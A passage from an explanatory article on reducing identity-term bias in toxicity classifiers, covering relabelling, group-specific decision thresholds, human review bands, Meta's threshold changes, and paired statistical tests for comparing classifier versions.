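They did much less for African American English. Zhou and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect from its wording. They took the African American English tweets that annotators had labelled toxic and had GPT-3, an early large language model, rewrite them in a dialect more common among white Americans. If a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless, they changed the original's label to non-toxic. This affected 954 tweets, or 12% of the African American English tweets labelled toxic. The researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% of them.

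| | False positive rate, African American English | Tweets flagged, Black authors | Tweets flagged, white authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Hardest third of tweets | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

The last two columns come from a separate set of tweets whose authors had stated their race. Training on the hardest tweets reduced the gap between Black and white authors only from 5.4 to 5.3 percentage points, while corrected labels reduced it to 3.7. The true improvement could be larger or smaller than the first column shows, because the test labels probably contain the same mistakes as the training labels.

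Zhou and colleagues warn against using GPT-3's rewriting in a product and recommend hiring annotators who speak the dialect. Rewriting also doesn't work for identity terms, because replacing "gay" with "straight" changes a sentence's meaning. Jigsaw had found the labels accurate for Wikipedia comments containing "gay", so relabelling them would have corrected little. Relabelling is more promising for reclaimed slurs and for swear words used as emphasis, because annotators who don't know the usage are likely to mistake a friendly remark for abuse.

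## Changing the decision threshold

A site that uses another company's classifier usually cannot retrain it, but it can choose the score above which it acts. It can raise the threshold for all comments, set a separate threshold for comments that mention a particular group, or send comments with middling scores to human moderators. The first two options reduce false positives but let more abuse through. The third can avoid much of that extra abuse if the site has enough moderators.

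### One higher threshold for all comments

At a threshold of 0.7, the platform in the worked example flags 2% of harmless background comments and 12% of harmless comments that mention the group. The table shows what might happen if the platform raised the threshold to 0.8 for all comments. The figures for 0.8 are assumed, because they cannot be calculated from the error counts at 0.7.

| | Background, 0.7 | Background, 0.8 | Group, 0.7 | Group, 0.8 |
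|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 180 | 90 | 84 | 49 |
| False positive rate | 2% | 1% | 12% | 7% |
| Misses | 300 | 420 | 45 | 75 |
| False negative rate | 30% | 42% | 15% | 25% |

The gap between the two false positive rates shrinks from 10 percentage points to 6, but a harmless comment that mentions the group is now seven times as likely as a background comment to be a false positive, up from six times. Whether the change looks like a success therefore depends on which of these two measures is reported. For people who write about the group, the drop from 84 false positives to 49 probably matters more than the ratio, but the classifier is no less biased than before.

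Across all comments, the higher threshold produces 125 fewer false positives but misses 150 more toxic comments. This may be a good trade for a site that deletes comments automatically, but it is a worse one for a site that only asks people to reconsider before they post, because a false positive does less harm there.

Jigsaw told VentureBeat that most Perspective users set their thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, and that it particularly wanted to reduce false positives in that range. Coral, which makes comment software for news sites, used 0.8 as its default, according to its help page *Toxic Comments*. Perspective's documentation, which survives in a copy on ModsysML's *Google* page, suggests 0.7 or 0.9 for social scientists who study harassment. It suggests 0.9 or 0.95 for developers who filter training data, because low thresholds "increase the potential for bias".

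A high threshold stops many of the errors that people have found by typing in sentences. In AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google*, a harmless comment whose author offers a personal story "as a gay man" scored 0.30 in English, 0.71 in German and 0.05 in French. A site with a threshold of 0.7 would flag only the German version, and one with a threshold of 0.8 would flag none. But the German version is still much closer to 0.8 than the French one, so a mild swear word or a little sarcasm might push it over.

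Jigsaw also changed how its public demonstration page presented scores. Robyn Speer, who wrote the ConceptNet post about Perspective, reported in an April 2018 update that Jigsaw had lowered all the scores on the page and now labeled text below a certain score "not toxic", without fundamentally changing the model. Speer called this remedy "weak sauce". The label corrects a misunderstanding, since a score of 0.3 was never meant to indicate that a sentence is toxic. But harmless sentences about some groups can still score higher than the same sentences about others, and lowering all the scores makes the difference harder for visitors to notice.

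### Shifted scores and wrongly ordered scores

A separate threshold completely corrects a bias that raises the score of every comment mentioning a group by the same amount. Suppose a classifier adds 0.1 to each of these scores, a shift that the average equality gap would detect. If the platform uses a threshold of 0.8 for those comments and 0.7 for the rest, it makes the same decisions as it would with an unbiased classifier and a single threshold of 0.7.

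Changing the decision threshold affects how many posts the platform acts on, but not how the classifier ranks them. If a harmless post about coming out scores 0.85 and an insult aimed at gay people scores 0.75, any threshold low enough to catch the insult also catches the harmless post.

The classifier in the worked example has both faults. Suppose the platform keeps the threshold at 0.7 for background comments and raises it to 0.9 for comments that mention the group. The group's false positives fall from 84 to 14, which is 2% of its harmless comments and matches the background rate. The number of abusive comments missed in the group rises from 45 to 120, or 40%, while the background rate stays at 30%. If the classifier had only shifted the group's scores, both error rates would now match. The 10-point gap remains because the classifier is worse at telling abuse from harmless speech when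 a comment mentions the group. Only a better classifier can close that gap.

### Separate thresholds for each group

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, worked out how to choose such thresholds for any classifier. They define two standards of fairness. A classifier satisfies equalized odds if its decisions do not depend on the group once the true label is known:

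P(flag | group, label) = P(flag | background, label), for both labels

For a toxicity classifier, equalized odds means equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups. A weaker standard, equal opportunity, requires equal rates only among people who deserve the better outcome, such as borrowers who would repay a loan. In moderation, the better outcome is for a comment to stay up, so equal opportunity requires only equal false positive rates. The threshold of 0.9 for the group meets this requirement.

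A platform can check whether the stricter standard is achievable by plotting a curve for each group that shows the false positive rate and the share of abuse caught at every threshold. If the classifier has only shifted a group's scores, the group's curve matches the background's, but the same point corresponds to a different threshold on each. The platform can then equalize both error rates by using one fixed threshold for the group and another for the background. If the curves do not meet at a useful point, no pair of fixed thresholds can do this.

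Hardt and colleagues solve this by making some decisions at random. They set two thresholds for a group, always flag comments above the higher one, never flag comments below the lower one, and flag those in between with a fixed probability. This can equalise both error rates, but it cannot improve on the classifier's performance for the group it handles worst. In the worked example, the platform could match the group's rates of 2% and 40% only by making the classifier worse on background comments, so that it missed 400 toxic ones instead of 300. One way is to apply the 0.7 threshold to a random 85% of background comments and ignore the score for the rest, flagging about one in fifty of those at random. Few platforms would want to defend that policy, so equal false positive rates are a more realistic aim.

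The method needs only the scores, the labels and the groups, so it works on a classifier that the platform can't retrain. Hardt and colleagues also argue that it gives organisations a reason to improve their classifiers, because it shifts the burden of poor predictions from the disadvantaged group to the organisation. This argument is plausible for a bank, which loses money when a borrower defaults, but weaker for moderation. When a platform raises the threshold for comments about gay people and misses more abuse as a result, gay people suffer much of the harm.

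### Tests on toxicity classifiers

Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, tried Hardt's method and an alternative on more than a dozen language models that they had trained to detect toxic text. They compared comments that mention a religion, a race or a gender with comments that do not, and measured unfairness as the larger of the gaps in false positive and false negative rates. On this measure, the worked example starts at 15 points, which is its gap in false negative rates. A shared threshold of 0.8 raises it to 17, and a threshold of 0.9 for the group alone reduces it to 10.

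Hardt's method reduced the gaps effectively but did not let the researchers accept a smaller improvement in return for fewer additional errors. The alternative adjusts the scores before applying a threshold and lets developers choose how large a gap to allow. In one case, for comments that mention religion, it halved the unfairness measure while accuracy fell by 2%, which is a good result for a method that needs no retraining. However, comments about Christians, Muslims and atheists counted as one group, so the result does not show that comments about each of them benefited.

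Surana gave individual groups their own thresholds and found almost no benefit. For each group, Surana used one set of comments to find the threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 that brought the group's overall error rate closest to the background's, then tested that threshold on another set. The table shows how far each group's error rate exceeded the background's in the test.

| Comments that mention | Common threshold of 0.5 | Group's own threshold |
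|---|---|---|
| White people | 19.9 points | 19.7 points |
| Muslims | 9.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Men | 5.1 points | 4.7 points |
| Christians | 3.8 points | 3.0 points |
| Women | 3.6 points | 4.7 points |

Surana's explanation is that a small number of harmless comments in each group have extremely high scores, so no threshold can separate them from abuse. That does not fit this classifier well, because only 0.5% of the harmless comments about white people, or about one comment, scored above 0.9. More likely, the classifier ranked comments about white people poorly across the whole range of scores. Its AUC within that group was 0.763, compared with 0.940 for all comments.

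Small samples also made it hard to find good thresholds. The test set contained 247 comments about Muslims, so the apparent worsening for that group amounts to about five comments. A platform that wants separate thresholds therefore needs many labeled comments for each group and must check the thresholds on comments it did not use to choose them.

### Objections to group thresholds

With separate thresholds, a platform treats similar comments differently. Suppose the comments "gay people are idiots" and "accountants are idiots" both score 0.85. If the threshold is 0.9 for comments about gay people and 0.7 for the rest, the platform removes only the insult to accountants. Once people know the rule, they can also add a group's name to an insult to get the more lenient threshold.

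Supporters of group thresholds can reply that comments with equal scores are not always equally likely to be toxic. In the worked example, 57% of the 210 background comments scoring between 0.7 and 0.8 are toxic, compared with 46% of the group's comments in that range. Surana found a related problem in real data, where the classifier's scores were close to the true probability of toxicity for background comments but much less reliable for every identity group tested. A common threshold can therefore lead the platform to act on weaker evidence when a comment mentions the group.

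This reply justifies a higher threshold for the group, but not necessarily one as high as 0.9. Of the group's comments scored between 0.8 and 0.9, 56% are toxic, almost the same share as among background comments scored between 0.7 and 0.8. If the platform wanted to act on equally strong evidence for both, it would use 0.8 for the group, and the group's false positive rate would still be 7%. To bring that rate down to 2%, the platform has to leave up comments that are as likely to be toxic as some of the background comments it removes. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that a score can be accurate within each group and still fail to give equal error rates. They call an adjustment that makes up for this "corrective discrimination". In cases like this, a platform has to choose between equal error rates and acting on equally strong evidence for both groups.

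The platform also has to detect which comments mention the group, including those that use none of the listed terms. If its detector misses a fifth of the group's comments, those comments keep the 0.7 threshold. Assuming they are otherwise typical, the group's false positives rise from 14 to 28, or 4% of its harmless comments, which is double the rate the platform was aiming for.

The most serious objection is that a higher threshold weakens protection for people who already receive more abuse than others. In the example, 9% of comments mention the group. These comments account for 13% of the missed abuse when all comments share a threshold of 0.7, and 29% when the group's threshold is raised to 0.9. Some of this abuse may drive members of the group off the platform, which would defeat the purpose of protecting their harmless comments. One answer is to use the higher threshold only for automatic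 removal and have people read the group's comments that score between 0.7 and 0.9.

### A middle band for human review

There are 145 such comments in the example, 70 harmless and 75 toxic. If moderators judge all of them correctly, the group's false positives fall to 14, the same as with automatic removal at 0.9, and its missed abuse stays at 45, the same as with automatic removal at 0.7. If moderators get one in five wrong, the group has 28 false positives, still far fewer than with automatic removal at 0.7, and 60 misses, half as many as with automatic removal at 0.9.

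Reviewing every comment that scores between 0.7 and 0.8 avoids the need to detect the group. Moderators then read 275 comments, or 2.5% of the total. If they make no mistakes, the platform has the 139 false positives of the 0.8 threshold and the 345 misses of the 0.7 threshold. The inequality remains, though, because review delays 5% of the group's harmless comments and only 1% of the background's, and the false positive rates for automatic removal are still 7% and 1%.

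Perspective's documentation describes two ways to divide moderation work. A site with few moderators might publish everything that scores below 0.9 and have people check the rest before publication. A large publisher that reads every comment might spend extra time on those scoring between 0.3 and 0.7, where the model's predictions are uncertain. Coral warned the author when a comment scored above the threshold and let them rewrite it. If the new version still scored too high, a moderator decided whether to publish it.

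*Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021), from Jigsaw and Google, compares two ways of choosing which comments moderators review. Classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments scored about a million comments from the Civil Comments dataset. Simulated moderators then reviewed either the comments with the highest toxicity scores or those the classifier was least certain about, with scores closest to 0.5. Reviewing the uncertain comments consistently worked better across different classifiers and amounts of review.

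Their formula for the result is

Accuracy with review = accuracy without review + share of comments reviewed × share of reviewed comments that the classifier got wrong

In the worked example, the classifier alone classifies 94.5% of comments correctly at a threshold of 0.7. Moderators review the 2.5% of comments that score between 0.7 and 0.8 and find that the classifier got 45% of them wrong. Correcting these errors raises accuracy to 95.6%. Reviewing the group's 194 comments that score above 0.9 would achieve much less, because moderators would find only 14 errors.

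The study assumed that moderators are always right, which is optimistic given how much raters disagree about toxicity. It also measured overall performance, not errors by identity group, and Surana found that the groups benefit unequally. In Surana's test, the platform set aside the comments the ordinary classifier was least certain about and used the classifier's decisions for the rest. With 10% of comments set aside, the error rate on the remainder fell from 5.35% to 2.41%. The error rate for comments about Muslims had exceeded the background rate by 9.3 percentage points, and this gap fell to 2.2. For comments about white people, the gap fell only from 19.9 to 13.1 points. It was still 11.4 points when the platform set aside 30% of all comments, which is more than most sites could review.

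Reviewing only the comments the classifier is least certain about misses the errors it makes confidently. The training method also matters. Surana trained another version with a method that keeps adding weight to whichever group has the largest errors. When the platform set aside that version's least certain comments, the error rate on the rest went up. A platform that relies on a review band should also check a random sample of comments outside it, especially high-scoring ones that mention an identity.

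### Facebook's rules for different targets

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has changed its automatic enforcement several times in ways that resemble these options. The best documented early case concerns the group that a comment attacks. *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* (Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly, 2020) describes internal documents that The Washington Post had obtained. Since mid-2019, Facebook had let its software delete hate speech without human review, under the same rules for every group. In June 2020, the three derogatory terms it removed most often were "white trash", a gay slur and "cracker". The software also often removed Black users' posts describing discrimination, because such posts can criticize white people.

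Facebook then weighted different kinds of attack by how much harm people thought they did. "Gay people are disgusting" would get higher priority for automatic removal than "Men are pigs". As a first step, engineers stopped the software from automatically deleting contemptuous comments about "Whites", "men" and "Americans". Users could still report these comments, and Facebook still counted them as hate speech. According to the documents, the change led to roughly 10,000 fewer deletions a day.

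In effect, this sets a group threshold so high that the software never acts on its own. The change addressed an error that a list of frequently attacked groups might miss, because the word that triggered removal was often "white" and the author was often Black. But many of the 10,000 posts broke Facebook's rules, so the figure is not a count of the false positives the change prevented. According to Dwoskin and colleagues, Facebook did not collect data on whether some groups had more content removed than others.

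Facebook's researchers had wanted to go further and retune the system to catch more hate speech against minority groups. They had asked thousands of users to rank abusive posts, and even white conservatives consistently rated attacks on minority groups as the most harmful. Axios' *Facebook sidelined hate speech study* (2021) summarizes later reporting by the Post that Facebook decided against the researchers' recommendations.

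### Lower thresholds during the war in Gaza

After the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, hateful comments surged on Instagram, and Meta lowered its filters' thresholds to make them stricter. The hateful comments continued, especially from the Palestinian territories, so Meta tightened the filters again "but only there", according to the Wall Street Journal story *Inside Meta, Debate Over What’s Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023).

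The Journal also reported the thresholds. The Markup's *Demoted, Deleted, and Denied* (2024) explains that Meta normally hid a post if its systems were 80% certain that it was hostile speech, but lowered this to 40% for parts of the Middle East. The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023) gives the later figure for the Palestinian market as 25%. At that threshold, Meta could hide a post that the classifier rated 75% likely to be acceptable.

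In the sources used here, Meta confirmed the general change but not these percentages. It told its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews its moderation decisions, that it had lowered the thresholds for hate speech, incitement, and bullying and harassment for content from Israel and Gaza in all languages. The Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* decision notes that this made mistaken removals more likely, and that Meta had not restored the old thresholds by 11 December 2023.

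According to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, Meta's reason for the extra reduction was that more comments from Palestinians broke the rules, so it needed a lower threshold to get the same results as elsewhere. This aim is also a form of equality between groups, but it works against equal false positive rates. In the worked example, 3.3% of the background comments that stay up at a threshold of 0.7 are toxic, compared with 6.8% of the group's. To bring the group's share down to 3.3%, the platform would have to lower the group's threshold and flag even more than 12% of the group's harmless comments.

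The lower threshold was particularly risky because the classifier was probably less accurate for this group. The Intercept reports that an audit Meta had commissioned earlier found its Arabic classifiers were likely to be less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. Meta also admitted internally that it was not using its Hebrew hostile speech classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data for the classifier to work properly, so a threshold for those comments would have had no effect.

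Human Rights Watch's *Meta’s Broken Promises* (2023) documents 1,050 cases in which Facebook or Instagram removed or restricted peaceful content about the conflict, 1,049 of which supported Palestine. Most of the cases came from people who answered a public call, so they do not show how often Meta made mistakes or how many of the mistakes were due to the thresholds. Meta told the organisation that its temporary measures could inadvertently limit harmless content. Responding to accusations of bias, it told The Markup that it did not deliberately suppress any particular voice. Meta did not publish error rates for its automated systems, which would have been the best evidence on whether harmless Palestinian posts disappeared more often than others.

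### Higher thresholds since 2025

In January 2025, Meta raised the thresholds of its automated systems and in some cases required several layers of review before removal, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). It also turned off systems that made too many mistakes and began to rely more on user reports for less serious violations. Meta had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and it estimated that one or two in ten of these removals may have been mistakes. By the end of March 2025, it had halved mistakes in the United States.

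Somewhat more abuse seems to have stayed up. Meta's estimate of the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose by roughly 15%, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and its estimate for violent and graphic content rose by roughly 40%, from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Both are still small shares of all content. Meta attributed the first increase to a spike in sharing in March, and the second partly to more sharing and partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes. It reported little change for most other kinds of violation.

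The effect of higher thresholds can't be isolated from these figures, because Meta changed several things at once. It also removed much less content. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook acted on 3.4 million items under its policy on hateful content, the lowest figure since 2018. Fewer removals would mean fewer mistaken removals even if the share of mistakes had not changed. The digital rights group SMEX adds that Meta also changed what it counted as a violation in January. Even if the prevalence of hate speech was stable under the narrower rules, it could have risen under the old ones.

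Later figures suggest that accuracy may also have improved. According to The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, Meta reported that more than 90% of removals on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 were correct, and that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. The second number is low mainly because Meta removes less than 1% of content. Both numbers combine all kinds of content and all users, and Meta's first-quarter report gives no breakdown by identity, so it is unknown whether the higher thresholds helped harmless posts about gay people or Muslims as much as they helped other posts.

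## Comparing two versions fairly

Unlike Meta, which changed several things at once, a platform that replaces one version of a classifier with another can keep everything else the same. The comparison has five steps:

1. Set aside a labeled test set that neither version trained on, and leave it unchanged.
2. Score every comment in it with both versions.
3. Choose a threshold for each version so that both work at the same operating point, for example by flagging the same share of all comments.
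4. Compare the two decisions on each comment, and count how many errors the new version fixed and how many it introduced.
5. Repeat the count for each identity group.

### One test set, scored twice

Saved scores are a poor substitute for scoring the comments again. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that changes to Perspective between comparisons of the same language models altered the results of 13 models and led to 24 changes in their ranking. Wikimedia's *New models coming to ORES notes August 19th 2016* (2016) advises users of ORES, a service that scores edits to Wikipedia, to discard stored scores whenever the version number changes.

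The way developers choose the test comments can also favor one version. Suppose the test set contains 1,000 non-toxic comments that mention a group, and the old version flags 120 of them. The new version fixes 50 of those errors but makes 20 new ones, so it flags 90. If the developers tested only the comments that the old version flagged, they would miss all 20 new errors and see errors fall from 120 to 70, a drop of 42%. Across all 1,000 comments, the drop is 25%.

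Twitter's test of its keywords probably had a mild form of this problem, because Yee and colleagues included tweets that the model in use at the time had scored high. If that model resembled the old version in the comparison, the sample contained too many of the old version's false positives and too few of the new version's.

Correcting labels can introduce the same kind of unfairness. If developers recheck only the comments that the new version got wrong, they will find that some were mislabeled and stop counting them as errors, while similar labeling mistakes still count against the old version. They should have raters recheck both versions' errors without knowing which version made which decision.

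### Matching the operating point

Suppose the "new" version is the old one with 0.1 subtracted from every score. At a threshold of 0.7, it flags exactly the comments that the old version scored above 0.8. The table uses the 11,000-comment platform from earlier sections, including the assumed error counts at 0.8.

| | Old version, threshold 0.7 | New version, threshold 0.7 | New version, threshold 0.6 |
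|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, all comments | 264 | 139 | 264 |
| Misses, all comments | 345 | 495 | 345 |
| False positive rate, identity group | 12% | 7% | 12% |

The new version is no better than the old one at telling abuse from harmless speech (see the last column). A platform that kept the threshold at 0.7 could truthfully report that the group's false positive rate had fallen from 12% to 7%, but raising the old version's threshold would have produced the same drop, with the same extra misses.

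The quantity to hold equal depends on what the platform needs. If its moderators can read only a certain number of comments, it should choose thresholds at which both versions flag the same share. This requires no labels, so the platform can use a large sample of recent traffic. If it wants to keep catching the same share of abuse, it should match the overall false negative rate and then compare false positives. In both cases it should match the rates across all comments, because matching the share flagged within the identity group would hide much of the change it is trying to measure. It is also better to choose the thresholds on a separate sample, so that chance features of the test set don't influence them.

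ORES let tools request a threshold by its effect, such as the one that catches 90% of damaging edits. Wikimedia's *More/better model information and "threshold optimizations"* explains that a raw score, such as 0.956 for damage, doesn't predict how the model will perform on new edits.

A company whose clients set their own thresholds should also publish results at the old thresholds. Some clients will not adjust theirs, and the change in scores will affect their users whether or not the classifier has improved.

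### Comparing comment by comment

At matched operating points, the decisions on the 1,000 harmless comments look like this:

| | New version flags | New version does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Old version flags | 70 | 50 |
| Old version does not flag | 20 | 860 |

The false positive rate falls from 12% to 9%, a change of −3.0 percentage points. The uncertainty depends mainly on the comments whose decisions changed. If F is the number fixed, B the number newly wrong and n the number of comments, then

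Standard error = √(F + B − (F − B)²/n) / n

This gives √(70 − 0.9)/1,000, or 0.83 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from about −4.6 to −1.4 points.

The usual significance test for such pairs is McNemar's, from 1947:

McNemar statistic = (F − B)² / (F + B) = 30² / 70 = 12.9

If the new version were as likely to make a correct decision wrong as to make a wrong one correct, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and 12.9 about three times in 10,000. The formula does not include the 930 comments on which the versions agree.

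Some developers would instead treat 12% and 9% as results from two separate samples. The interval would then run from −5.7 to −0.3 points, much wider than necessary, because that calculation ignores that both versions scored the same comments. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) estimate in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that this mistake typically overstates the uncertainty for compressed language models by a factor of about 2.2, so real losses of accuracy can be mistaken for noise. With paired tests on about 20,000 questions, they could detect a loss as small as 0.3 percentage points.

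With less data, the same improvement may be indistinguishable from luck. Suppose the test set has only 100 harmless comments about the group, and the new version fixes 5 and breaks 2. The change is again −3 points. But seven tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as 5 to 2 45% of the time, so the exact p-value is 0.45.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, argue that this exact test is too cautious. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value and gives 0.29 here. Its false alarm rate never exceeded the intended 5% in the 9,595 scenarios they examined. The choice of test can matter in borderline cases. In a medical study of 21 children, the exact test gave 0.070 and the mid-p test gave 0.039. With five fixes and two breaks, neither test provides good evidence of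 improvement, but improvement is still possible because the approximate interval runs from −8 to +2 points.

The number of comments a platform needs depends on the size of the improvement and how often decisions change. If 7% of decisions change, as in the larger example, it needs about 600 harmless comments about the group for an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point fall, and about 5,500 for a 1-point fall. Twitter's test data fell far short of these numbers for some keywords, and Yee and colleagues concluded that the test set itself needs targeted sampling for the rarer ones.

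### Newly wrong comments

The 20 new errors matter even though the total fell. Each is a harmless comment that the old version did not flag, and the 50 corrections elsewhere do not help the person who wrote it. Researchers who study model updates call these errors negative flips. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) defined the negative flip rate as the share of all test items that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. In the example, it is 2%.

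Average accuracy is a poor guide to this rate. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that had the same design, training data and accuracy (78.3%), and differed only in their random starting values. Their outputs differed on 10.4% of the images. If each classifier was right on half of those images, replacing one with the other would turn about 5% of all decisions from right to wrong, with no gain in overall accuracy.

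Language classifiers have the same problem. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, retrained BERT with a new random seed, a number that determines the random choices in training. On four language tasks, this alone changed between 2.3% and 4.2% of the answers from right to wrong. They also tried a larger model in place of BERT on one task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Accuracy rose by 0.35 percentage points, but 2.8% of the answers changed from right to wrong.

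A fix for identity terms is especially likely to cause negative flips (examples the old version classified correctly and the new one gets wrong), because developers usually retrain on the old data plus the added examples. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) identifies this procedure as a cause of many negative flips.

Xie and colleagues tested two ways to reduce negative flips. The first penalised the new model for departing from the old model's output on training examples where the new model had introduced an error. The second trained five models and used the majority decision. When they moved to the larger model, the penalty cut negative flips by 36% on average, and voting cut them by 21%. When they changed only the random seed, voting worked better, cutting negative flips by 56%, compared with 31% for the penalty.

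Training a new version to copy the old one's scores could preserve some of the bias that developers want to remove, even if they copy only correct decisions. For example, the old version may have caught an insult mainly because it contained "gay", and a new version trained to reproduce that score could learn to rely on the word too. None of these experiments measured errors on identity terms, so a platform would have to check for them itself.

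*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes another approach, in which developers keep the old model alongside the new one and, for each item, choose between their predictions or combine them. A platform could act only when both versions flag a comment. In the example, this would leave 70 false positives, fewer than either version has alone. But the platform would also miss every abusive comment that either version misses, so it should compare the combination with a single version at a higher threshold.

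Language models used as moderators can change their decisions even without an update. Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice on about 25,000 questions, with settings that should have made its answers repeatable. Rounding errors still switched 1.3% of the results between right and wrong, and changes in hardware or software raised this to as much as 2.8%. A platform should score its test set twice with the old version to learn how many changes to expect from noise.

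A high number of changed decisions does not by itself indicate harm. Two compressed versions of the same model differed from the original on 8.7% and 9.0% of questions. One was essentially as accurate as the original, while the other was clearly worse, with accuracy 0.8 percentage points lower.

### Chance differences between training runs

A paired test can show that one trained classifier makes fewer errors than another, but not that the added examples caused the improvement, because a second training run on the old data might have produced a similar improvement.

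In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) measured how much toxicity classifiers vary when only the random seed changes. They trained one model 40 times and kept the 35 versions whose accuracy was close to that of a published classifier. On average, two versions disagreed on 8.3% of the texts. At least two versions disagreed on 34% of the texts. That share was about 35% for texts attacking LGBTQ people and about 30% for misogynist or misandrist ones. Some of the test data was difficult by design, so the figures would probably be lower for ordinary comments. However, the classifiers also disagreed on some texts that human annotators had labeled unanimously.

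Differences between groups can vary even more than overall accuracy, as Baldini and colleagues found for language models trained to detect toxic text. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023), Ganesh, Chang and colleagues traced the cause in small networks trained on census data and photographs. They trained the same network 50 times and found that the gap between women's and men's error rates varied widely, and much more than overall performance. Three methods for reducing bias, including reweighting, did not remove the variation.

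Nearly all of the variation between runs came from the order of the training examples. The examples a network processes last strongly influence its final state, and predictions for small groups are the least stable. The gap even changed from one pass through the training data to the next. Ganesh and colleagues suggest using this variation within a single run to estimate the variation between runs, which helps when training a large model several times would take too much compute.

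A developer can also get a flattering result by stopping training at the right moment. If they save a copy of the classifier after every training pass and pick the one with the smallest gap on the test set, part of that copy's advantage will be luck. They can avoid this by picking the copy on one set of comments and testing it on another.

Suppose five training runs on the old data give the group false positive rates between 9% and 13%, and the single new version has a rate of 9%. The platform can reasonably release the new version, since its users will encounter only that one. But it has little reason to think that the added examples lowered the rate or that the same method will work next time. To judge the method, it needs several runs of each version. Dixon and colleagues used ten. Ganesh and colleagues cite research on clinical texts in which the benefits of bias mitigation were no longer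 statistically significant after the researchers accounted for chance differences in training.

### Extra data and familiar terms

If the new version also trained on more data, several runs are still not enough for a fair comparison. Baldini and colleagues found that extra training data could keep reducing the gaps between groups after accuracy had stopped improving. Added comments about gay people might therefore help simply by increasing the amount of training data. A control version with the same amount of randomly chosen data can test for this, as in Dixon and colleagues' experiment.

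Developers can also make a fix look more general than it is by testing only the terms they used to design it. They can test it better by setting aside some identity terms at random, adding no training examples for them, and reporting their results separately. Garg and colleagues found that a penalty for unequal scores worked almost perfectly on the terms used in training and hardly at all on others.

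Choosing the terms with the highest measured error rates also makes retraining look more effective than it is. Suppose 50 terms each have a true false positive rate of 10%, and each is measured on 100 harmless comments. By chance, the ten highest measured rates will average about 14%. If the developers retrain the classifier and test those ten terms on fresh comments, the average will fall to about 10% even if the retraining did nothing. They can avoid being misled by scoring the fresh comments with the old version too, because its rate will also be about 10%.

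### Lucky results among many groups

If a platform tests 50 groups at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it should expect two or three significant results. The chance of at least one is 92% if the groups' results are independent. A report that mentions only the best group is therefore almost no evidence of a real improvement.

Holm's correction deals with this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) reports four comparisons between classifiers, one of which had a p-value of 0.035. That looks significant, but the correction raised it to 0.104. The improvement from 120 false positives to 90 would remain significant even if it were the best of 50 results, because its p-value of about 0.0003 becomes roughly 0.017. A platform can also name in advance the few groups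 that the fix is meant to help, and correct only for those.

A platform can adapt Kübler and colleagues' max drop test to check whether any group has become worse off. Suppose decisions changed for 30 harmless comments in each of 50 groups, and in one group 25 of the 30 changes were new errors. The platform simulates a coin toss for every changed comment to decide whether the change is a new error or a correction, records the highest number of new errors in any group, and repeats this thousands of times. A group with at least 25 new errors would appear in only about 0.8% of the simulations, so the deterioration is probably real. Adding up the results for all 50 groups could hide it if other groups improved. The simulation treats the groups as independent, which is only approximately true because some comments mention several of them.

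### Noise in the gaps between groups

Even a correct list of error rates can exaggerate how much the groups differ. If 50 groups all have an underlying false positive rate of 10%, and each is tested on 100 harmless comments, sampling noise alone will typically produce a gap of around 13 percentage points between the highest and lowest measured rates. With 400 comments per group, the gap will be about 7 points.

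Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that this affects every common summary they examined of differences between groups, including the gap between best and worst. For the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, the inflation has a simple form:

Expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

Suppose the standard deviation of the measured false positive rates is 4 points and each rate has a standard error of 3 points. The estimated true variance is 16 − 9 = 7, so the true standard deviation is about 2.6 points.

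This inflation can make a new version look fairer than the old one. If the platform enlarges its test set between releases, the measured gap will shrink even if the classifier hasn't changed. The gap also shrinks if the new version flags fewer comments of every kind. When the underlying false positive rate falls from 10% to 5% for all 50 groups, the gap produced by noise alone falls from about 13 points to about 10. Comparing both versions on the same test set at matched operating points removes most of this effect.

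Confidence intervals need a correction too. Developers often compute them by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the test data and repeating the calculation on each. This resampling adds noise to the noise already in the test data. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true performance, so the true variance between groups was zero, but ordinary 95% intervals never included zero in 1,000 trials. When they subtracted both sources of noise, the intervals included the true value in 93% to 99.7% of trials across four scenarios. When they applied this method to a model that predicts income, they could no longer rule out that it recognised high earners equally well in every racial group and age group.

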